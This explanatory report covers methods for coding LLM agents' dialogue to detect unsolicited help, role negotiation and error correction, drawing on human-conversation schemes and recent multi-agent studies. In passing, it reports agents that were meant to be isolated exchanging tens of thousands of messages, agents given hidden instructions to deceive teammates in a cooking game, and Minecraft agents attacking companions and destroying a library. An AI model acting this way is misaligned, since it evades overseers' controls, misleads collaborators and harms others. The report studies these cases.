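# Detecting emergent cooperation among LLM agents by coding their dialogue: unsolicited help, role negotiation and error correction

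## What does it mean to code agents' conversations for cooperation?

Coding is a method that social scientists use to turn conversation into data. A researcher divides a recording or written record into pieces and gives each piece a label with a written definition, such as "request", "offer" or "disagreement". The researcher can then count the labels and compare groups. The method was developed for human talk, for instance between doctors and patients or within work teams. Researchers now also apply it to conversations between software agents built on large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude).

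Researchers code agents' conversations to find out whether the agents cooperate when nobody has told them to. Cooperation here means roughly what it does in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026): agents work towards a shared goal, and one may help another with something outside its own responsibility. The question is pressing because Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, many of them asking for or giving help.

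### Agents, channels and transcripts

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, with tools or a message channel, in pursuit of a task. The model by itself only takes in and produces text. A surrounding program, the scaffold, lets it run commands, edit files or search the web, and returns the results to it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. At each step the model writes some text, which often begins with reasoning and usually calls a tool. The tool's output or error message becomes part of the input for the next step. This repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost, which may take a handful of calls or several thousand.

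Agents can form a group once they share a channel, and these channels vary widely. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven different models into one group chat with a fictional project to plan, such as a food delivery app on a budget of €50,000. In CooperBench, two coding agents work on separate copies of the same software, and each receives the other's messages in its input at its next step. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave five agents private workspaces and a common message board, which an agent sees only if it chooses to open it. Someone coding messages from such a board can't assume that a post was read. In some of the study's conditions, agents running Claude Fable 5.1 posted summaries of their results that none of their peers read.

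The transcript is the ordered record of what the agents said and did in one run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what such records usually hold: prompts and instructions, responses and tool calls, and, depending on the set-up, tool outputs, file operations and the model's reasoning. Where available, the reasoning can distinguish cases that look identical in the messages. Eichhorn and colleagues found one agent that planned to share its observations but never did, and others that stayed silent after judging a request for data irrelevant or untrustworthy.

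Transcripts can also be very long. *Transect* (2026), a paper on software for reading them, describes one evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That is too much for people to read in full, so researchers code a sample or use another language model as a coder.

### Codes and units

A code is a label with a written definition that a coder gives to a piece of a transcript. The full set of codes, with rules for doubtful cases, is the codebook. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) gives a simple example, although its conversations are between a person and an agent. In each round, the user talked with the agent and then decided whether to cooperate or defect. Two researchers coded the user's words as explicit cooperation, implicit cooperation, defection, vague or none. If the user changed position during the round, they coded the last statement. Of 1,260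 rounds, they coded 594 as explicit cooperation, 197 as implicit cooperation and 30 as defection.

The researchers labeled what each user said without seeing what the user decided. If they had known the decision, they might have read a promise into the words of someone who went on to cooperate. Because the labels recorded only what users said, the study could compare them with what users did. The same precaution makes sense for agents, because their messages and actions appear together in the transcript.

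The unit is the piece of transcript that receives a code. The usual candidates, the utterance and the turn, come from research on human conversation. *Frequency of GP communication addressing the patient's resources and coping strategies*, a study of family doctors, defined an utterance as the smallest meaningful verbal expression and a turn as the stretch during which the doctor has the floor. Its coders labelled whole turns and applied more than one code where the content changed partway through. An agent may likewise answer a question, warn of a bug and propose a new division of work in a single message. Eichhorn and colleagues had a language model split 1,243 messages wherever the purpose changed, which produced 3,326 units. Each unit could have several labels.

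Coders can also use larger units. Dubois and colleagues distinguish signals in a single message, in a whole transcript, and across a population of transcripts. The choice of unit can change how common a behaviour appears. In El Kandoussi's main series of 21 runs, agents responded to the loss of a group member 13 times, across six runs. The behaviour therefore appears in more than a quarter of runs but in only roughly one in a hundred messages, if those six runs were of average length.

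### Three behaviours

Unsolicited help is an act that serves another agent's task and that this agent did not ask the helper to do. El Kandoussi's group chats included an eighth model that the provider had withdrawn, so every call to it returned a withdrawal notice. The prompts did not mention absent members, but in two of the 13 events another agent took over the missing model's share of the work.

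Role negotiation is an exchange in which agents propose, contest or accept who does what. The agents in Eichhorn and colleagues' study had to predict the outputs of hidden mathematical functions, and each could test a function at only a few points, so they benefited from not testing the same point twice. One agent wrote "please HOLD your queries", and a peer answered, "I am holding all 8 of my queries per task". In another exchange, an agent offered to run two particular tests if everyone agreed, and a peer told it not to. Both exchanges count as role negotiation, even though the peer rejected the offer in the second.

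In error correction, one agent identifies a fault in another's work or belief, and one of them deals with it. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), four agents cooked soup in a version of the video game Overcooked and chatted while they moved. In some games, one player had hidden instructions to announce a job and then do something else. A teammate wrote: "Player 2, the tomatoes are already in the pot—I'll go serve". The teammate corrects a false impression of the kitchen and changes its own plan accordingly.

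Coders need the surrounding conversation to identify unsolicited help, role negotiation and error correction. Help is unsolicited only if no request came before it, and proposing a role counts as negotiation only if another agent replies. Coding also depends heavily on uptake, meaning a later message or action in which the recipient uses what the other agent said.

### Why the final score is not enough

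Tests of agents usually report only whether the task succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues object that a pass-or-fail result leaves out the actions, tool calls and reasoning behind it. This is a serious loss for the study of cooperation, because agents can complete a task without cooperating, or cooperate and still fail.

A team can succeed with hardly any cooperation. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) studied people playing Overcooked with trained artificial partners. In many of the game's kitchens, one player can make the soup alone while the other stands idle, and the score may be much the same as if they had shared the work. The study therefore counted interdependent actions, in which one player brings about a condition that the other's later action requires. For example, one player puts an onion on the counter, and the other picks it up and cooks it. Merely passing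 an onion back and forth does not count, nor does passing one that never goes into a soup. Teams that scored well often showed little of this interdependence.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game in a shared code repository. Agents running older models edited the same files, produced conflicting changes and abandoned many of them. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, got most of their changes into the shared version, "but only by hardly working together at all". Each agent kept largely to its own files. Anyone who looked only at the share of accepted changes would mistake them for good collaborators. A third model, Sonnet 5, also had a high share of accepted changes, but its agents did work on the same files.

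Agents may coordinate without discussing it. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) examined 8,511 conflicts, nearly all between agents that wanted the same goal, and had the agents settle them without negotiating. One model, Gemma 4 12B, reached agreement 99% of the time. For all seven models, the team finished sooner on average than under a fixed tie-breaking rule, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps. Coding dialogue therefore has limits, as scores do. A coder who searched those runs for negotiation would find none and could wrongly conclude that the agents had failed to coordinate.

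Teams also fail despite a good deal of cooperation. Khatua and colleagues gave each of two agents a feature to add to the same software, then merged the results and tested them. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashes between edits but made no significant difference to success. One pair agreed on who would edit which lines, and the agreement worked, but the task failed because the two had never discussed what values their code should use. A coder would be right to record a successful negotiation in that failed run. Newer models may well succeed more often than these 2025 ones, but the example does not depend on the success rate.

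With models of late 2026, Eichhorn and colleagues still found that more messages did not always bring better results. They compared groups with and without a message board, on a scale where a perfect score is one. DeepSeek V4 Pro agents posted about eight messages per run and gained nothing from the board. GPT-6 Astra agents posted 35 and gained 0.10, while Gemini 4 Argon agents posted about 28 and gained 0.31. The researchers' reading of the transcripts suggests a reason that scores and message counts would not have revealed. Argon agents arranged who would test what before they had used up their tests, whereas Astra agents tended to pool results afterwards.

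### Agreement, validity and emergence

If a study reports many messages coded as help, we need to answer three questions before we can call this emergent cooperation. Each question requires a different kind of evidence.

If two people who read the same transcript separately give it different labels, the counts depend on who read it. Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. In *Words or Deeds?* kappa was .81 for the five categories. It rose to .97 once the researchers merged explicit with implicit cooperation and vague with none, so most disagreements were over these finer distinctions and few were over whether a person had promised to cooperate at all.

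Coders can agree with each other and still both be wrong about whether a message is cooperative. El Kandoussi used two language models as coders, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.86) on which messages responded to the failed group member. A human coder then read 609 messages and found that the models had made a systematic mistake by counting messages that simply addressed everyone in the chat by name. Confusing pointing out an error with making one can even reverse a study's conclusion. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), agents that reported a teammate's wrong figure received the same mark as agents that asserted a wrong figure themselves. By that measure, letting the agents broadcast to one another raised the error rate from 0.34 to 0.57. When only the agents' own assertions were counted, broadcasting lowered the rate from 0.15 to 0.02.

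Validity also fails when an agent writes cooperatively without acting that way. The faulty player in Heo and colleagues' kitchen would write "I'll handle the pot" and then go elsewhere. A coder would be correct to label this message a commitment, but the team received no help. Less deliberate cases are probably common, because training or a prompt can make a model write courteously whether or not it then cooperates. In this report, "scripted politeness" refers to such wording.

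Cooperation is emergent if it arises in the interaction without an instruction to produce it. The corrections in the kitchen game were genuine, but Heo and colleagues had assigned the roles in advance and asked the agents to point out bottlenecks, so the corrections are poor evidence of spontaneous cooperation. Elsewhere, whether cooperation was emergent depends on the behaviour in question. Khatua and colleagues call the role division in their successful runs emergent because no prompt asked for it, while Eichhorn and colleagues describe the same benchmark as one that instructs agents to coordinate. Both descriptions can be true if the agents were told to coordinate and worked out for themselves that dividing roles was a way to do it.

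Even a very slight prompt can change agents' behaviour. El Kandoussi told each agent only its nickname and the names of the others, with no roles or advice on how to behave. When he removed those two lines, the different models' patterns of behaviour became about as similar as those of identical copies of one model. Eichhorn and colleagues withheld the message board, leaving agents a shared folder that their instructions didn't mention. No agent tried to communicate when the folder was empty, but when it held a note from a fictitious agent asking to share data, agents running four of the five models tested wrote messages of their own, though nobody had instructed them to reply.

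## How is a coding scheme for agent dialogue built?

To build a coding scheme, researchers first decide which pieces of the transcript to label, then choose the codes, write rules for applying them and test the rules on a small sample. They revise the rules until coders can use them, and finalize them before coding the main data. Researchers who study agents can borrow a good deal from schemes for human conversation, which sociologists, linguists and education researchers have been building since at least the 1940s.

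### Choosing the unit

Building a coding scheme starts with deciding what counts as one unit of behaviour, because every count depends on it. Robert Bales, a Harvard sociologist who studied small groups, defined the unit in *Interaction Process Analysis* (1950) as the smallest piece of behaviour, spoken or not, that an observer can classify. If a speaker calls a problem complicated, difficult and perhaps insoluble, that makes three units, and a passing clause about yesterday's discussion of the problem makes a fourth.

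*Coding Dialogs with the DAMSL Annotation Scheme*, by the computer scientists Mark Core and James Allen, divides speech by function instead, starting a new unit only when the speaker begins to do something different. "We'll get that couch" and "how about that end table?" are two units, because the first is a decision and the second is a suggestion. A plan to take a train to one town, pick up wagons in a second and load oranges in a third is one unit, although it has three clauses. Bales's observers would have given it three labels, so an agent that writes long plans would look busier under his rule.

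Whole turns are simpler to code. *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 Chinese teenagers practising English with a voice chatbot. The researchers coded turn by turn because coders can easily agree on where the speaker changes. They allowed up to two codes per turn, and 4,922 turns received 6,957 codes. This limit suits short spoken turns, but many agent messages would need more than two codes.

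### Taking codes from theory or from transcripts

Some researchers write their codes before they read any transcripts. The codes used by He and colleagues came from theories of language teaching, and so included separate codes for three ways of correcting a learner's mistake. Codes from theory fit the research question, but they may miss behaviour the theory does not cover. Other researchers read a sample of transcripts and name what they find. Their codes fit that material well, but sometimes too closely. Bales complained that lists made for one study could hardly be used for another group.

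Bales drew his categories from both observation and theory. In the autumn of 1946 he sat in on the meetings of seven Harvard colleagues and tried to invent a category for each remark on the spot. The remarks soon began to repeat. He arranged the resulting list according to his theory of how groups solve problems, then tested and revised it at further meetings. Over eleven or twelve major revisions, the number of categories ranged from five to more than eighty. He merged some that observers could not reliably tell apart, and ended with twelve.

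### Schemes borrowed from human conversation

Bales's twelve categories fall into four groups.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Positive reactions | 1. Shows solidarity, gives help; 2. Jokes, releases tension; 3. Agrees |
| Attempted answers | 4. Gives a suggestion; 5. Gives an opinion; 6. Gives information |
| Questions | 7. Asks for information; 8. Asks for an opinion; 9. Asks for a suggestion |
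| Negative reactions | 10. Disagrees; 11. Shows tension, asks for help; 12. Shows antagonism |

Observers sat behind a one-way mirror and scored each act as it happened, along with who addressed whom. *A Set of Categories for the Analysis of Small Group Interaction* (Bales, 1950) illustrates this with a fictional meeting about a budget. When the chairman reminds everyone of an earlier decision, the observer writes "1-0" beside category 6, meaning member 1 gave information to the whole group. When member 2 asks the chairman whether anybody has gone over the spending, the observer writes "2-1" beside category 7.

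By then Bales had scored 22,970 acts in groups ranging from nursery-school children to college staff. Opinions made up 30% of them and information 21%. Category 1, which covers help as well as praise, thanks and affection, made up only 1%. It does not distinguish offering to do something from doing it. A study of unsolicited help would therefore have to split the category, and Bales expected users of his scheme to do this where a study required it.

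Bales also told his observers to judge each act from the recipient's point of view and to ignore anything they knew about the speaker that the recipient did not. For agents, this would mean labelling a message without looking at the sender's private reasoning or the name of its model. The recipient could not see that reasoning, though it may help to explain the message afterwards.

Core and Allen's scheme, DAMSL (Dialog Act Markup in Several Layers), lets one utterance have several labels. Its forward-looking functions describe how an utterance affects what comes next, as when it makes a claim, asks for information, requests an action, offers an option, or commits the speaker to something. Its backward-looking functions describe how the utterance responds to what came before, for example by answering a question or accepting or rejecting a proposal.

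*Draft of DAMSL* (Allen and Core, 1997), the scheme's coding manual, shows why forward-looking and backward-looking codes are both useful. In one example, a person says to take a train to Avon via Bath, and another replies, "How about we go via Corning instead". The forward-looking code records that the reply offers an option. The backward-looking code is "hold", because the reply leaves the original proposal undecided. If the second person flatly says to go via Corning, the reply requests an action and rejects part of the proposal. A coder of role negotiation likewise needs to know what an agent is proposing and how it has responded to the previous proposal.

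DAMSL is less helpful for the other two behaviours. It distinguishes offers, which depend on the listener's agreement, from commitments, which do not, but has no label for whether the speaker carried out either. Its code for corrections covers only cases where the hearer thinks the speaker misspoke, so a different code is needed when an agent means what it says but is wrong. Coders using DAMSL also often could not tell whether "okay" accepted a proposal or only acknowledged it. The international standards body ISO (2020) kept the principle that one unit can have several functions in its standard for labelling dialogue, which also covers conversations among more than two participants.

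Education researchers have developed other schemes for students who learn in groups. Some label moves such as planning, explaining and questioning. Others record whose work a remark regulates. *Bridging Talk and Thought* (2026), for example, separates remarks that regulate the speaker's own work from those that regulate a partner's or the whole group's.

Wu, Zhang and Lu (2026), in *A Simulation-Based Method for Testing Collaborative Learning Scaffolds*, adapted coding schemes for collaborative learning to simulated students. Five student agents and a teacher agent, all running GPT-4o, discussed classical Chinese poems. Drawing on three earlier publications about collaborative learning, the researchers wrote nine behaviour codes for the students: ineffective, plan, monitor, reflect, elaborate, support, question, rebut and explain. Each code had a rule and a sample phrase, and each speech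 received one code. Separate yes-or-no labels recorded whether the speech was fluent, repetitive, contradictory, relevant or original. These labels could overlap, so a speech that repeated a classmate's point and then added a new one counted as both repetitive and original. Two researchers coded a fifth of the material, with a kappa of .73 for the behaviour codes, and GPT-4o coded the rest.

Some of the borrowed codes fitted the agents poorly. "Ineffective" was meant for students who say nothing or wander off the subject, and no student agent ever did. Repetition was much more common, occurring in about 64% of student speeches when the agents answered directly and 44% when their prompts made them reason in several steps before speaking. "Support" requires a clear statement of agreement at the start, so an opening that is merely polite may be counted as support. "Rebut" records that one agent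 disagreed with another, but not whether the objection was correct or whether anyone acted on it.

The codes also reflected the prompts, which had assigned the roles of leader, supporter, explainer, rebutter and summariser. The supporter did the most supporting, and the rebutter did the most questioning and rebutting. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that the simulation worked, which was reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't show whether agents would have divided up the discussion by themselves.

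### Writing the rules, piloting and freezing

Even when a definition sounds clear, coders may be unsure how to apply it. In *An Empirical Investigation of Proposals in Collaborative Dialogues*, Di Eugenio, Moore and colleagues applied an early version of the DAMSL scheme to typed conversations between pairs of people who had to furnish two rooms from a shared budget. One participant wrote, "i have a blue sofa for 300". This message is information if nobody has mentioned a sofa yet, but it is a proposal to buy the blue sofa if the partner has just described a more expensive one.

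Three coders working from the general manual disagreed strongly about the forward-looking functions, so the team wrote rules specific to the task. For example, an utterance about a particular purchase counted as a request for action if the type, price, colour and room were all settled. Anything vaguer counted only as putting forward an option. Two coders then reached a kappa of .83 on statements and .72 on attempts to influence the partner. Kappa was only .54 on accepting and rejecting proposals, for which the team had not yet written such rules. This suggests that the task-specific rules improved agreement, although the researchers noted that the labels for accepting and rejecting were also rarer, which can lower kappa.

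A good coding scheme has rules for when to apply a code and when not to. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026), three annotators added both kinds of rule, with examples and borderline cases, to an existing scheme for supportive conversations. They met twice a week, coded the same sample separately, compared their disagreements and revised the definitions. They introduced the categories a few at a time and used the full set only after practising each group. Agreement was still uneven, with kappa ranging from .336 to .935 across categories.

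Coders may also share a rule that nobody has written down. *From Tool to Teammate* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) studied 659 sessions with an AI tutor and used a coding agent to examine where a language model's labels differed from those of human coders. The study found that the humans had consistently treated confusion as a sign of engagement, although their instructions did not mention this. The rule may well be sensible, but it has to go into the codebook. Otherwise the original coders will agree with one another, but a new coder using the same codebook will get different results.

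A pilot is meant to expose such problems. For *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of programmers' sessions with coding agents, two annotators revised the codebook until they agreed on every label for ten cases. Ten cases may be enough to catch unclear wording in a common code, but a behaviour that occurs in one message in a hundred would be missing from ten random messages about 90% of the time. A pilot for unsolicited help should therefore include some transcripts chosen because they seem likely to contain it, and the researchers should keep these out of the main counts.

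After the pilot, researchers freeze the codebook. Otherwise they might keep adjusting its definitions while looking at the main results, perhaps without noticing, until the expected pattern appeared. El Kandoussi froze his codebook after about 35 pilot runs and excluded those runs from his statistics.

Researchers should also hide outcomes and experimental conditions from the coders. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. As an additional check on its coding, the study gave Claude Opus 5 the frozen codebook word for word and had it label 286 observations without knowing the players' identities, the experimental condition or the result. Hiding this information is harder when agents work on files, because an agent may quote its own instructions in a message and a test result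 in the log may reveal how the run ended. Researchers can remove model names, system prompts and final scores, but not every clue without damaging the transcript.

### What changes with agents

Allen and Core noticed that one turn in a typed conversation may contain several separate exchanges, and the next turn may answer them in any order. In their example, a participant offers some furniture and then apologises for being slow. The partner responds to the apology first and accepts part of the offer later. This problem is even more pressing in agent dialogue. The coder therefore has to record which earlier unit each reply answers and, among three or more agents, should also record the recipient.

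Messages to the whole group need coding rules that a conversation between two people doesn't. If an agent asks everyone for help, coders must decide whether it has asked each member. If it proposes a division of work and only one teammate replies, they must decide whether the others have agreed. Bales's "1-0" records that a message went to everybody, but the codebook still needs rules for these cases. It might treat a request to the group as a request to every member, and silence as no answer.

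Near-duplicate messages inflate the counts. Bales's observers scored each act as it happened and had no time to check whether somebody had already expressed the idea, but someone coding a stored transcript can check. DAMSL already has a label for a claim that repeats an earlier one. With a similar label for plans, coders would not count one agent posting the same plan five times as five acts of negotiation.

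The biggest change is that the coder also has a log of the agents' actions. Bales's observers could score nods and sighs, but a coder who reads only the agents' messages will miss actions they don't mention, such as repairing a teammate's code. The log also shows whether an agent kept a promise. Bales deliberately left out judgments that need hindsight, such as whether a suggestion solved the problem, but a coder of cooperation needs some of them. Two passes therefore seem best. In the first, the coder labels the messages with the log hidden. In the second, the coder uses the log to label actions and to check what happened after offers and complaints.

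### An invented example

The small codebook below covers unsolicited help, role negotiation and error correction. The coder applies "help given" and "fault addressed" in the second pass and the other codes in the first.

| Code | Apply when | Do not apply when |
|---|---|---|
| Help offered | An agent says it will do something for another agent's task, and that agent has not asked it to | The agent accepts a job that someone proposed for it |
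| Help given | The log shows an agent working on another agent's task without having been asked | A request came first, including a request to the whole group |
| Role proposed | An agent suggests who should do a job | The agent restates a division that the group has already agreed |
| Role contested | An agent rejects a proposed role or suggests a different one | The agent objects only to how to do the job |
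| Role accepted | An agent agrees to a proposed role | The agent only praises the plan |
| Fault named | An agent says that another agent's work or belief is wrong | The agent reports its own mistake |
| Fault addressed | Either agent changes the work or belief in response | The agent only thanks or apologises |

A new unit begins when the function or the recipient changes, and a unit can have several codes. Coders label restatements "repeat". Role negotiation requires a proposal and at least one reply. Error correction requires a real fault that one agent names and that the same or another agent addresses.

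In the following invented transcript, agents A, B and C write a script to clean temperature readings taken in Lapland in January. Their prompt is to produce one working script, with no instructions about roles, helping or checking one another's work.

| Line | Invented message | Invented log | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A suggests to everyone, "I'll convert the dates, B can remove duplicates and C can handle missing readings." | No action | Role proposed |
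| 2 | B replies to A, "I've already read the notes on date formats, so I'd rather do the dates. Could you take the duplicates?" | No action | Role contested (answers 1) |
| 3 | A agrees with B, "Fine, you do the dates and I'll do the duplicates." | A and B each write their part | Role accepted (answers 2) |
| 4a | C tells everyone, "Great plan, team! I'll handle the missing readings." | C writes this part | Role accepted (answers 1) |
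| 4b | C adds, "And I'll write tests for everybody's code too!" | C never writes a test | Help offered; not kept |
| 5 | A reminds everyone, "B has the dates, I have the duplicates and C has the missing readings." | No action | Repeat (of 3 and 4a) |
| 6 | A informs B, "Your date code crashed on blank cells, so I added a check." | A edits B's code, and the crash stops | Fault named, fault addressed, help given; the fault was real |
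| 7a | B thanks A, "That works, thanks." | B reuses the check elsewhere | No code; uptake of 6 |
| 7b | B then tells C, "You left in the negative temperatures. Those are errors, so please delete them." | No action | Fault named; there was no fault |
| 8 | C answers B, "Good catch, fixed!" | C's code now deletes all readings below zero | Fault addressed (answers 7b) |

Lines 1 to 4a form a single role negotiation. B contests the proposal, A gives way, and C accepts the job A suggested for it. Line 5 mentions all three roles but doesn't change them, so it doesn't count as a second negotiation.

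Line 4b is the friendliest in the transcript, and nothing in the messages suggests that C will break its promise. Bales's category 1 would cover both this offer and A's repair in line 6. DAMSL would label the offer only as a commitment. The sample codebook gives the two lines different codes, and the second pass marks the promise as not kept.

A's repair in line 6 counts as both unsolicited help and error correction. A researcher can report it under each heading but should not add the two totals, because that would count the repair twice. Coding the repair as help also depends on how the roles are coded. It was help only because the agents had assigned the dates to B in lines 2 and 3. If A's original proposal had stood, the same edit would have been part of A's own job.

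In lines 7b and 8, B points out what it takes to be a problem, and C thanks B and changes the code. The change introduces an error, because temperatures in Lapland in January are usually below zero and the script now deletes most of the good data. A coder who relied on the messages would count two corrections in this run, when there was one correction and one new error. To tell them apart, the coder needs to know where and when the readings were taken.

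Coders could disagree even about this short transcript. One might read line 4b as a role proposal, since C volunteers for a job that nobody has assigned, and the codebook allows either reading. If this were a pilot, the researchers could add a rule that volunteering counts as a role proposal only when the agent asks the others to agree. C did not ask, so line 4b would still be coded as an offer of help.

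## When does help count as unsolicited?

Help counts as unsolicited if it serves another agent's task, that agent did not ask the helper for it, and the helper's own assignment did not require it. A coder can check the log for whether the act was useful to the other agent, the earlier messages for a request, and the helper's prompt for what it was assigned to do.

### The three conditions

To tell whether an act serves another agent's task, the coder has to know what that agent is trying to do. *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* (Aime, Broesch and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with North American toddlers in which an experimenter either picked up a fallen can or left it lying, and moments later dropped the can again without noticing. By the age of about two, children handed it back only if the experimenter had wanted it the first time. In a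 similar test that Aime and colleagues ran in rural Vanuatu, nineteen children also helped more often when the experimenter's wishes were clear than when they were ambiguous. An agent that deletes a teammate's old file may be tidying up or destroying a backup, and the coder can only tell which from what the teammate has written or done about that file.

It can also be hard to tell whether anyone asked. In *Recruitment*, Kendrick and Drew (2016) collected about 300 cases in which one person needed help, using video recordings of friends, relatives and colleagues. Some people asked outright. Others mentioned a problem, swore, or visibly struggled. One woman complained about having to eat in front of the researchers' camera, and a housemate offered to turn it off. Sometimes the helper acted before there was any sign of trouble, as when a woman slid her chair forward to let a friend get past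 to a ringing phone. Kendrick and Drew argue that only a request obliges the other person to help, while the other signals create an opportunity and the helper has to work out what would be useful.

Coders of agent dialogue can use a workable rule that counts help as unsolicited unless the recipient asked for it. "Please fix my parser" is a request, but "my parser crashes on blank lines" only reports a problem, so a repair that follows the second message is unsolicited. Aime and colleagues would call that repair reactive, because they class help as reactive if it answers either a request or a clear cue. They call help proactive only if there was neither, in which case the recipient may not know about the problem. The choice of definition could change the counts a great deal, because agents often report errors to one another. Coders can apply either definition later if they record whether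 the helper acted on a request, a report of trouble or no visible prompt.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) sorts favours between agents into solicited (the beneficiary asked the helper), volunteered (the helper acted on a request to someone else) and spontaneous. It does not count offers without a completed act. Volunteered and spontaneous favours can both be unsolicited help under this report's definition, because the beneficiary did not ask the helper in either case.

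Research on human teams similarly distinguishes information that people "push" to teammates from information that teammates "pull" by asking. In *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication*, Butchibabu, Sparano-Huiban and colleagues (2016) had 13 teams of four people search a simulated building for coloured blocks. Two researchers separately sorted the messages, distinguishing unrequested information from commands and requests, with a kappa of .89. On the two harder tasks, the five fastest teams sent unrequested information at a higher rate than the five slowest. But the category included messages such as "I am in Room A1", which often helped nobody. The researchers therefore separated news about the blocks the team needed next from other status updates, and on the easiest task the slowest teams sent more of the status updates. Counting every unrequested message an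 agent sends would similarly overstate how much it helps.

The block-hunters also had to tell one another what they saw to do their job well, so the definition needs its condition about the helper's own assignment. *Feeling Gratitude and Depletion*, a paper on workplace help, treats helping a colleague as discretionary and says the formal reward system does not directly recognise it. An agent's assignment is the work set out in its prompt, plus any job it has accepted from the group. Anthropic set 45 agents to find security flaws in software and asked them to review one another's findings, so each review was part of the job, even if nobody had requested that particular one.

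Another of Anthropic's experiments is closer to the boundary. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as which candidate to hire or which property to buy. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. An agent that mentions the decisive fact helps the group greatly, but this is not unsolicited help, because the agents' task was to reach a decision together, which included sharing what they knew.

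### Volunteers in Minecraft

*AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) described three kinds of unprompted help, or "volunteer behaviors", among language-model agents working together in the video game Minecraft to make items such as paper and bookshelves. In an example of the first, an agent called Alice planned to gather sugar cane for paper while Bob waited, and Bob suggested that they both gather it. In the second, Alice had the sugar cane and Bob had the crafting table, so Alice offered to drop her materials for him to use. In the third, Alice and Bob had finished their own jobs and offered to help Charlie, who still needed leather.

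Only the offer to Charlie fits the definition well. Bob's suggestion about the sugar cane changes who does what, so it is better coded as role negotiation. Alice's materials had to reach the crafting table, and making the paper was as much her task as Bob's. By contrast, Alice and Bob had no jobs of their own left when they offered to help with Charlie's. Although the agents shared a goal, Charlie's part was no longer Alice and Bob's assignment once they had divided up the work.

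Even so, this is weak evidence of spontaneous help. The group could not finish until Charlie had his leather, and the software regularly brought the agents together to decide what to do next, which encouraged them to propose something. Chen, Su and colleagues also gave examples without coding the transcripts or counting how often agents helped. The researchers saw other agents attack their companions or destroy a village library to get materials. Without counts, it is unclear whether helpful or harmful behaviour was more typical.

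### A message board that agents could ignore

Eichhorn and colleagues avoided the problem of a shared goal by scoring each agent only on its own work. They tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, always in groups of five copies of the same model. Each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden functions. Each function turned six numbers into one output, but only three of the six mattered, and the agent did not know which. In the main comparison, an agent could try eight sets of numbers per function. All five agents had the same eight functions, though nobody told them so, so together they could have tried 40 different sets for each.

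The agents then submitted code, which the researchers tested on 4,096 new inputs per function. Each function's score was 1/(1 + MSE), where MSE is the average squared difference between the predicted and true outputs. A perfect prediction scores 1, and code that always answers zero scores about 0.5. The researchers averaged the scores over functions and agents.

Each agent was prompted to aim for a high mean score across its own tasks. In half the runs, the prompt also included a sentence about an available shared message board and the tools for reading it and posting to it. The prompt did not mention other agents or suggest using the board, so posting was never part of the assignment. The table gives averages over ten runs with the board and ten without.

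| Model | Messages per run | Score without board | Change with board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.4 | 0.679 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.5 | 0.629 | +0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27.7 | 0.652 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 0.583 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.1 | 0.582 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6.9 | 0.600 | +0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.617 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.6 | 0.615 | −0.01 |
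| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.1 | 0.502 | +0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0.577 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0.527 | −0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 0.504 | +0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 0.443 | +0.01 |

Models that did well alone tended to post more, but only three of them improved much. Argon rose from .629 to .943 and overtook Sol and Astra, which had done better than it without the board.

The researchers labelled the messages with the DAMSL dialogue-act scheme. Assertions made up 92% of Fable's units and 94% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's, and neither model asked for information or answered a question. Sol and Astra asked for information and committed to future actions more often than Argon did. Argon gave more directives (18% of its units, compared with 9% for Astra and 8% for Sol) and also made and accepted more proposals.

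DAMSL has no label for unsolicited help, and the study did not count it, but the profiles suggest where it would appear. In groups where agents asked everyone for data, much of what their peers then posted was solicited. The clearest cases of unsolicited sharing came from Fable's agents, which posted results that no peer had asked for. However, when these agents had eight tries per function, only 4% of them read anything a peer had posted, so the shared results reached almost none of them.

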